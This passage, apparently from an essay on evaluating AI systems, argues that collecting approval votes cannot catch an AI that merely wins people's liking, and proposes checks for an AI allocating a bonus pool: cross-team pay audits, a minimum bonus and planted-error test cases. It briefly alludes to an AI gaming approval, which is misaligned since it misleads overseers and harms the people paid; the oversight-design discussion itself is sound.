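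Collecting more votes would not fix these problems, so a developer also needs checks that an AI can't pass merely by being liked. For the bonus pool, these could include audits that compare pay across hundreds of teams, a minimum bonus for each person, and test cases in which the firm plants an error in the data to see whether the AI catches it. The developer could then use approval to help choose among the systems that pass.
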